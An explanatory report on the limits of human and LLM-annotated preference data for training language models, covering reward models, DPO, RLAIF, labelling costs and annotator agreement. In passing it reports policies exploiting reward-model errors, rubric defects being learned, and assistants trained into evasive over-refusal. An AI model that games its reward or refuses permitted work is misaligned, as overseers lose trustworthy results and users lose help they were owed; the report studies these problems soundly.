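# Limits of human and LLM-annotated preference data for aligning language models

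## What is preference data, and what is it criticised for?

Preference data records which response to a prompt an annotator judged better. A prompt is whatever a person types into a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect prompts with two or more responses each and ask the annotator, who may be a person or another language model, which response is better. The prompts, responses and judgments together form a preference dataset, which developers use to train the model to write more responses of the preferred kind.

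Language models need this training because they first learn to predict text, which is different from responding well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Comparisons are useful for this training because people often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with making it popular. By 2023 it was the main way developers prepared chatbots for release.

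### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model writes two responses. Response A is three sentences long and recommends blotting, cold water and a mild detergent. Response B is longer and friendlier, but recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. An annotator reads both and picks A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, A as the preferred response and B as the other.

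Developers use many thousands of such rows to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, so that it outputs a single number, a score for the response, instead of text. The annotator never gave a number, only a choice, so the developers need an assumption about how hidden scores produce visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

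$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Say a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula turns it into a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

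$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})}}$$

Here the annotator chose A, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and the correction to the scores would have been larger and in the opposite direction.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The gap encodes the proportion of people who prefer each response. If 100 people compare the two responses and 73 pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The reward model learns the same gap whether the other 27 were careless, believed the advice about the hot wash, or liked the friendlier tone.

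*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of whether score gaps predict people's choices as the formula requires. The gaps predicted choices very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident.

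The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, an earlier copy of the policy. The policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's scores from the two reward models rose by similar amounts. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the one held back.

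Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the stage that trains it. Any given reward has a known best policy under the RLHF penalty, and Rafailov and colleagues inverted that relation, so that a policy implies a reward. The implied reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The fraction is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and the developer sets the constant $\beta$. The extra term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. Developers can therefore replace the scores in the loss with these log ratios and train the policy directly on the rows. If the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B relative to the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the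 gap is 0.14 and the implied chance of preferring A is only 53%, so the row still has a strong effect on training. DPO keeps the labels and the Bradley–Terry assumption, so problems with either also affect DPO.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the procedure but replaces the human annotator with a language model. The term and the practice come from *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and asked it to choose a response in multiple-choice form. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In the basic version, the label was the probability the model assigned to each option. They trained their reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons, all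 about harmlessness, and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the original RLAIF still relied partly on human labels. Part of the motive was that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which had made the company's earlier assistant evasive.

### Who labelled what

Four public datasets come up again and again in arguments about preference data, and they differ most in who did the judging.

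For Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless), Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the worse one. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also rated how strong each preference was, but the training treated all comparisons that passed a minimum strength equally.

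Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), at the chip company Nvidia, took the opposite approach in *HelpSteer2*. They wrote detailed guidelines, assigned several annotators to each response and excluded about half of all annotations before release. They also removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because their annotators could not judge them.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators, arguing that money, time and knowledge limit what people can label. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt side by side and wrote a reason for each score.

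In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants around the world and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They steered many of the conversations towards values and controversial topics, and gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response.

| Dataset | Annotators | Source of the responses | Form of the label | Size |
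|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers on MTurk and Upwork | Anthropic's own models | Choice between two, at each turn | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 people in the US, through the vendor Scale AI | Mostly Nvidia's own models | Five ratings from 0 to 4, by at least three people | 10,681 prompts, two responses each |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | A pool of 17 models | Four ratings from 1 to 5 | 63,967 prompts, four responses each |
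| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 21 models | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1–100 | 8,011 conversations |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the "human preferences" in the technical literature are whatever these annotators think. It adds that project managers and paying clients, rather than the annotators, often choose which values take priority.

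### Where preference data stands in 2026

Preference data is no longer the only source of rewards. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or code with tests, a short program can check whether a response is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says that such a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model does. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers dropped RLHF because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had a programmatic check, so they never had to train a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the signal.

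No such program exists for the wool jumper, or for most advice, conversation and writing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes a common arrangement in which checkers score whatever can be checked and a reward model trained on curated pairwise preferences scores the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, also ends with a round of RLHF, but its developers bought no new labels. They took 75,815 prompts from Anthropic HH, ignored that dataset's labels during training, and scored responses with an existing open reward model. The recipe therefore still depends on preference labels, through a reward model that somebody else trained.

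Rubrics are the newer alternative for open-ended tasks. A rubric splits quality into written criteria ("warns against hot water"), an LLM judge marks a response on each, and the marks add up to a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. The judge is the weak point because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, rubrics make training depend heavily on the judge's quality. *RubricCraft* (2026) adds that using a rubric as a reward also trains the policy towards the rubric's defects.

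Rubrics do not always replace preference data. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes rubrics and another applies them, and it trains both by reinforcement learning using only pairwise preferences. *C2* (2026) trains a rubric-based reward model on 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset then more than two years old. Some researchers also still collect new human comparisons when the hard part is weighing criteria against one another. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, does this for plans to undo damage caused by a computer-operating AI. A language model with a rubric has to infer from its pretraining how much each criterion should count in a given case, whereas a reward model can learn the weights from people's choices.

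This fits what Bai and colleagues expected in 2022, that human feedback would have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. So the faults of preference data still matter for open-ended helpfulness, tone and judgment, but much less for mathematics and code. That conclusion rests on published training recipes, and the largest closed laboratories may use preference data differently.

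### Four criticisms

A compact statement of the case against annotated preference data comes from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, which Shi and colleagues published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. They propose to build preference pairs from what users say in real conversations with a chatbot, and they justify the proposal with four faults in the usual datasets:

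- **Cost:** human annotation takes so much time and money that it is hard to scale up.
- **Subjectivity:** human judgments vary with the annotator, and a small group may not stand for anyone else.
- **Mismatch with real users:** what annotators prefer, whether they are people or GPT-4, may differ from what users prefer.
- **Feedback loops:** when a model supplies the labels, the models that learn from them may come to reflect its biases more and more.

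Of the four criticisms, cost and subjectivity apply to human annotators, the feedback loop applies to LLM annotators, and mismatch applies to both. A developer who switches to GPT-4, as Cui and colleagues did, can avoid the first two but risks creating a feedback loop. Shi and colleagues don't fully separate subjectivity from mismatch, since they object to subjective annotators partly because those annotators differ from real users. They support the four criticisms mostly by citing earlier work, not by measuring the problems themselves.

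All four appear in the 2023 survey of problems with RLHF by Casper and colleagues, a group of some thirty researchers. They sorted the problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could fix, and fundamental ones, which would need some other method.

Cost is a fundamental problem because budgets are always finite, so developers trade quality against quantity, for instance by leaving out long conversations. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued for automation on the grounds that human labels were becoming more expensive and less useful as models caught up with the people judging them. Disagreement between people is also a fundamental problem. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects and conclude that no single reward function can represent a diverse society, because training favours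 the majority's preferences and treats everyone else's as noise.

They considered the other two at least partly tractable. Selecting representative annotators is difficult but possible in principle, and so is collecting prompts that resemble real use. Their account of compounding error is broader than the one in WildFeedback because it doesn't require an LLM annotator. If the reward model overrates some feature, the policy produces more of it, the feature fills the next batch of responses to be labelled, and the alternatives that could have exposed the mistake disappear. They were wary of AI labels but didn't dismiss them. In three sets of experiments, people had disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases, and somebody still has to make sure that the model giving the feedback is aligned.

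They also warned that cost pressure would push companies to take free data from the users of their products, and that such data can be biased or even poisoned. This warning applies directly to the remedy that Shi and colleagues propose.

### Four kinds of error

These criticisms need different evidence, because the errors behind them behave differently as labels accumulate. The wool jumper shows how.

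Cost affects the accuracy of preference data indirectly, by limiting how many labels a developer can buy, and more labels reduce only random error. Suppose everyone who reads carefully prefers A, but each annotator misclicks or skims one time in five. A single label is then wrong 20% of the time. The majority of three independent labels is wrong about 10% of the time, at three times the price. Even without the extra labels, the reward model would still rank A above B, but with a smaller gap. To show that random error does harm, a critic has to show that annotators contradict themselves or each other, and that the developer can't afford enough repeat labels.

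Disagreement alone does not prove random error, though. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, such as misread instructions, from differences in what people value. Clearer guidelines reduce the errors but only hide the differences in values.

Errors that annotators share are worse than random errors and harder to detect. If most annotators prefer the longer, friendlier response and miss the hot wash, B wins, and adding more labels makes that result more secure. Agreement between annotators would be high, so it wouldn't reveal the error. Detecting it requires experiments that change one feature, such as length, while holding quality fixed, or comparison with the judgments of people who checked the facts.

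A preference dataset has sampling error when its annotators and prompts differ from the model's users and what they ask about, even if the labels correctly record the annotators' own preferences. Collecting more labels from the same pool does not reduce this error. A critic has to show both that the pool differs from the users and that the difference changes which response is preferred, since two very different groups may prefer the same response.

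Compounding error only shows over time. An LLM annotator that favours friendly responses will probably pass some of that preference on to the model trained on its labels. This counts as amplification only if the trained model shows the preference more often than the annotator or the data it learned from. To establish a feedback loop, researchers have to measure the trait before and after training, and preferably have the new model label the data for another round.

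## What do labels cost, and can an LLM supply them for less?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate that one human preference label costs $0.67 and one GPT-4 label costs $0.06. They based both figures on public price lists from September 2023, not on records of what anyone paid. They made the comparison alongside a larger experiment at Google on whether AI labels can replace human ones.

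Each item to label was a Reddit post with two candidate summaries, averaging 304 words in total. Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 to classify 1,000 units of text, with 50 words to a unit. That averages about $0.11 per unit, and 304 words make about six units, so labeling one item would cost about $0.67.

LLM prices go by tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The instructions, the post and the summaries came to 830 tokens, and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning before it chose. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. Because LLM annotators tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped. The cost in dollars was therefore

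$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx 0.057$$

The ratio is nearly twelve to one, but both prices are rough estimates. Google's price was for text classification in general. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts, and the work of setting up LLM labelling. The comparison also omits quality control. Nvidia discarded about half of its annotations for HelpSteer2. A developer who does the same but wants three good labels per comparison has to buy six, for about $4.

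The LLM price is also too low because it counts only the first of two passes in the method that Lee and colleagues describe. The model first writes its reasoning, then reads the prompt and the reasoning again to give a label. Including the second pass would bring the price to about $0.11. The LLM labels also depended on human ones, because choosing a prompt meant testing up to 11 versions against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task.

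### The same sum at 2026 prices

The table repeats the calculation with OpenAI's listed prices for its GPT-6 models and the price on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The third column keeps the 61 tokens of reasoning, and the fourth assumes 1,000 because current models often reason at length before they answer.

| LLM annotator | Price per million tokens, read and written | Label with 61 tokens of reasoning | Label with 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
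|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (September 2023) | $30 and $60 | $0.057 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $0.023 | $0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $0.018 | $0.093 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.0045 | $0.023 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.0012 |

The 1,000 tokens are a guess, but 61 is probably too few for the largest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists "low" as the minimum reasoning setting. OpenAI also charges half price for batch jobs, which suit labelling well. Even at full price, Astra would have to write about 6,500 tokens per run for its label to cost as much as the human one did in 2023.

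A label from a top model may cost more than GPT-4's did if the model generates enough reasoning before answering, while a label from a small model costs almost nothing. The saving is worthwhile only if the small model labels well. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary comparisons and the smallest on 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

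### From crowdworkers to specialists

Human annotation has become more expensive, mainly because developers now hire different people. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a range of about $1 to $50 an hour for all kinds of data annotation, taken from a 2023 report by the journalist Josh Dzieza. General work still pays within that range. Built In, a technology careers site, lists up to $15 an hour at the labelling company Outlier and a starting rate of $20 at its competitor DataAnnotation.

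Specialists cost several times more:

- Mercor, a startup that recruits professionals to make training data, told CBS News for *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average. Its listings offered $50 for generalists and up to $350 for experts in psychiatry.
- Recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Bloomberg reported these rates, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed them in October.
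- A Mercor listing in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered financial advisers $90 to $150.

Most of these are advertised rates, and several are maximums, but they show how the price of a comparison rises when it needs a specialist. If a crowdworker earning $15 an hour spends three minutes comparing the Reddit summaries, the comparison costs $0.75, close to Google's old price. If a lawyer earning $105 an hour spends half an hour comparing two legal memos, it costs $52.50. That is seventy times as much, because the hourly rate is seven times higher and the work takes ten times longer. The published estimate includes neither factor.

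The companies that supply these people have grown very fast. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. The Information earlier reported that Handshake, a former job site for graduates, was taking in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. An annual rate projects recent sales over a full year, so for a company growing this quickly it is much higher than the money already received. Gross revenue also includes everything customers pay, and Mercor passes a significant share of that to the experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025).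 The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), apparently a New York Times piece, puts those payments at more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors.

None of this measures spending on preference labels. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that around 2020 suppliers sold crowd labour, including annotators who picked the better of two responses. From about 2024, he said, laboratories wanted experts who could build whole tasks, each with a simulated workplace, a request, and a rubric or test to grade the result. He put the price of a task at $50 to $10,000. A task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin. The only current use he mentioned for preference labels was to check whether an automatic grader ranks responses as people would.

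In *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Foody (2025) had already argued that the newer kind of data was far more efficient than RLHF. Foody sells tasks and so has every reason to call comparisons old-fashioned, but the job listings point the same way. The financial advisers, for example, would audit how a model builds a portfolio and plans a retirement. Mercor's rising revenue is therefore good evidence that expert judgment is expensive and in demand, but weak evidence about the price of a preference label.

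### Do AI labels train an equally good model?

Lee and colleagues tested whether an LLM could replace human annotators by having it label comparisons that humans had already labeled. They used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic HH. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning. Human raters judged the results, with three raters for each of about 2,000 inputs.

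| Which policy raters preferred | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | |
| AI labels over the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels over the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% |
| **Helpful dialogue** | | |
| AI labels over the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 52% | 50% |

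The adjustment matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, about 160 characters against 132, and raters often favour length. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating the length ratio to the chance of winning, then used it to estimate that chance at equal lengths. This removed much of the apparent gain on summaries, equally for both kinds of label. Before the adjustment, neither head-to-head result differed significantly from 50%. This does not prove that the two kinds of label are equal, but it does rule out a large advantage for human labels on these tasks.

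Raters called 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. But they marked only whether each response was harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic's crowdworkers were known to favor evasive answers, so a fair comparison would also have to score helpfulness on the same prompts.

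The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on LLM labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% on helpfulness, but they did not produce better policies. This is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of judging labels by that accuracy. Part of the explanation is that the held-out labels came from the same data collection as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on human labels could also learn those annotators' habits. The raters who judged the final policies had no reason to share those habits.

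In a second test on summaries, Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the LLM annotator. Labels from the first prompt matched human choices 78.0% of the time, and labels from the second matched 76.1%. Raters preferred the policy from the first prompt in 59% of head-to-head comparisons, a large effect for a two-point gap in agreement. But the reward model used to train that policy was less accurate than the other at predicting held-out human choices. With only two policies, this could be luck, as Lee and colleagues more or less concede. It is still a reason not to treat agreement with human labels as a measure of how useful the labels are for training.

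The set-up also favoured AI labels because the annotator was a much larger model than the policy, so the labels could reflect judgment that the policy lacked. A laboratory training its best model has no larger one to use as an annotator. When Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 to label summaries, raters still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. In another test, they dropped the reward model and had an LLM score each response directly during training. The policy started as an exact copy of that LLM, and after training it won 66% of helpfulness comparisons against the starting model. So a stronger annotator helps but isn't essential, at least for one round of training on short texts. The annotator's biases could build up over several rounds.

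### How often do LLM judges agree with people?

The best-known argument for LLM annotators is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. The summary data seems to support this. PaLM 2 matched the human label 78% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Lee and colleagues, estimated that two people labelling the same dataset agreed 73% to 77% of the time.

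These two numbers come from different sets of comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably the easy ones, but the human figure they give is for the whole dataset. People would probably agree more than 77% of the time on the easy pairs, so the claim that PaLM 2 matched them is unproven. On the two dialogue tasks, where Lee and colleagues didn't filter the pairs this way, PaLM 2's best scores were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

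There is also a ceiling on this kind of score. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator independently finds it with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If that comes to 75%, $p$ is about 85%. A perfect judge would therefore match a single human label only 85% of the time, and an LLM judge that scores 80% may be a better annotator than the people it disagrees with. Models in 2026 are far stronger than PaLM 2, but measuring how much better they judge requires several labels per comparison, or labels from people who checked the facts, rather than single crowd labels.

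Researchers now often use LLM judges to decide which of two trained models is better overall, a coarser task than labelling individual pairs of responses. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and four human annotators favoured the same model in all six of its comparisons, each with 250 pairs of responses. A judge that supplies noisy labels may still rank models correctly, because errors on individual pairs can cancel out in the total unless they always favour the same kind of response.

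The evidence on expert comparisons is mostly testimony. Foody said in the Sequoia talk that a frontier model can't reliably write grading criteria for its own mistakes. In Foody's example, Claude Fable might get half of the criteria right, which is too noisy to train on. Foody allowed exceptions for some coding and cybersecurity work, and for cases where a stronger model teaches a weaker one. That last exception covers the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, so the two accounts are compatible. Lee and colleagues also said that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. But neither they nor Foody measured how often an LLM judge and a specialist choose the same response, or how often two specialists do. The agreement rate between an LLM and a specialist would mean little without the rate between specialists, since two good lawyers may well prefer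 different memos.

### Which comparisons need a person?

Simply pooling human and LLM labels did not help Lee and colleagues, though buying both is the obvious plan if LLM labels are good enough for easy comparisons and doubtful for hard ones. When they trained a reward model on both kinds, the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when they used human labels alone. The difference was not significant.

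HyPER, a system by Miranda and colleagues (2025), instead sends some comparisons to people and the rest to an LLM. To build it, they took a dataset where every comparison had both a human and an LLM label, trained reward models on many different mixtures of the two, and measured each model's performance. They then fitted a second model to predict that performance from the features of the comparisons given human labels in each mixture. For a new set of comparisons, HyPER looks for the mixture with the highest predicted performance, and the developer pays people to label only the comparisons that mixture assigns to them.

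Miranda and colleagues tested HyPER only on reward models and on best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. They did not use the labels to train a policy, and Lee and colleagues had already found that a reward model that scores better may produce a worse policy. The method also saves nothing on the first dataset. A developer who switches to a stronger LLM annotator should probably refit the method, because the new model will make different mistakes.

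Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, did train policies, with a simpler rule for choosing. A small model, Qwen3-4B, predicts how likely a given person is to prefer response A, and three larger models make the same prediction. If the small model's probability is $\hat p$ and the average of the others is $\hat\mu$, the expected error of the small model's label is

$$\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$

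For the two answers about the wool jumper, if the small model and the larger ones all give A a 90% chance, the expected error is 0.09. If the small model gives A 90% but the larger models give it 30%, the error is 0.57. If all of them give it 50%, the error is 0.25. The budget therefore goes first to cases where the small model is confident and probably wrong, ahead of cases where every model is unsure. Ding and colleagues then weight the scores so that people whom the small model predicts badly get more of the budget.

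With true labels for 20% of comparisons and the small model's labels for the rest, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between using only AI labels and using only true ones. No human annotators took part, so the experiment doesn't show that human labels would give the same large saving. The "people" were synthetic personas, and the true labels were already in the dataset. The small model was also a weak annotator, which left more errors for the true labels to correct. With a stronger LLM annotator, the gap would probably be smaller.

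*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another way to combine human and LLM labels. For each new comparison, its developers find similar ones that already have human labels and show them to several LLMs as examples. They then combine the verdicts, first within each model and then across models. Both techniques had lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people on summaries. Eight examples in the prompt cut agreement to 69.8%, and averaging over repeated runs also reduced it. The newer method may avoid this problem because it uses stronger models and picks examples to suit each case, but the earlier result is a good reason to keep checking against human labels, as the Skywork developers do after each round.

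The most dramatic claim of savings, in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, also needs the most caution. The method trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using about 500 labels, and then uses it to label the rest of Anthropic HH. Human annotators preferred a model trained on the resulting labels in 76.2% of comparisons with a model trained on 50,000 original labels, but in only 52.6% of comparisons with a model trained on random labels. The 50,000-label model lost more heavily than the random-label one, so something probably went wrong in training it. If so, the 76.2% is a poor guide to how many human labels a developer can do without.

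### What a tight budget does to a dataset

Cost is a serious limit for small developers, and for everyone once the comparisons need specialists. At $0.67 each, the roughly 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic HH would cost about $109,000. That is a lot for a university group and not much for a large AI company. For comparison, Foody mentioned spending about $500,000 on computing for a single training run. At $52.50 each, the same $109,000 would buy about 2,100 comparisons from a lawyer.

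Cutting repeat labels is the easiest way for developers to save money, because labeling an old comparison again costs as much as labeling a new one and adds no new row to the dataset. The harm is that with one label per comparison, nobody can tell an annotator's mistake from a real difference of opinion.

The cost of recruiting, training and testing annotators, which the published estimate omits, puts similar pressure on the size of the annotator pool. Suppose this costs $50 per annotator (an invented figure). A hundred thousand labels at $0.67 each cost $67,000. Recruiting, training and testing adds $2,500 for 50 annotators, but $250,000 for 5,000, nearly four times the price of the labels. A developer who looks only at the number of labels will hire a few people to produce many labels each, and the dataset will record the tastes of those few people.

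An LLM annotator makes labels cheaper but doesn't replace the independent human opinions that developers gave up to save money. A developer can buy a hundred labels per comparison from GPT-6 Luna for a few cents, but they all come from one model. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 runs of PaLM 2 on each summary comparison, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Repeated runs of one model mostly share its mistakes, so combining them corrects fewer errors than combining labels from independent people. A developer could use the money saved on easy comparisons to pay for second and third human opinions on the hard ones.

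## How far do annotators agree with one another and with themselves?

Xu and colleagues point out that the best-known public preference datasets either have a single annotator per comparison or merge several labels into one. The evidence on agreement therefore comes mostly from the few datasets that keep every label, and from even fewer studies that asked the same person twice.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

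Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It looks impressive whenever one label is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly say "harmless" will mostly agree even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

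Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In this invented example, Anna and Ben answer two questions, each for 100 items.

| Question | Both give the first answer | Only Anna does | Only Ben does | Both give the second answer | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better, A or B? | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
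| Is it harmful or harmless? | 2 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

On the harm question, each annotator calls 7 of the 100 responses harmful. If they chose those 7 at random, both would say "harmless" 86.5% of the time (0.93 × 0.93) and both would say "harmful" 0.5% of the time, so they would agree 87% of the time. They actually agree 90% of the time, which is barely better. They agree on only 2 of the 12 responses that at least one of them calls harmful.

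Kappa is undefined when annotators give the same answer every time, because chance agreement is then also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, where annotators agreed on all 400 judgments of one question.

In ordinary preference pairs, a response is equally likely to win whether it is labeled A or B, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one.

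### What developers have reported

OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time (a kappa of roughly 0.46). A second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed with one another 77% of the time (roughly 0.54). In Anthropic's HH dataset, Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons (roughly 0.26).

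Agreement is not clearly higher in newer datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four human labels each, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so these values aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

The highest agreement comes from a narrower task in *Omni-Reward* (2025), where a small group of PhD students compared responses against a written criterion supplied with each pair. They reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, on a scale with the same endpoints as kappa, a related measure. *Omni-Reward* also discarded 23% of the samples because their criteria were vague or overly specific, and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. If alpha was calculated after the samples without consensus were removed, their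 removal explains part of the high agreement. Still, telling annotators which quality to judge should help, because they no longer have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone.

Category totals can also stay nearly the same when annotators disagree on many individual items. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic HH, annotators sorted 400 examples into harmful, unhelpful and acceptable, and then other annotators sorted them again. The number in each category hardly changed, but kappa was 0.50, which implies that about 30% of the examples switched category.

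### Why do annotators disagree?

Zhang and colleagues asked whether disagreement between annotators is noise, as people training reward models usually assume. They called a comparison contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. The HelpSteer2 figure includes comparisons that Nvidia had dropped from the public release because of high disagreement.

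They then read samples of contested comparisons and recorded possible causes. One comparison could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
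| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
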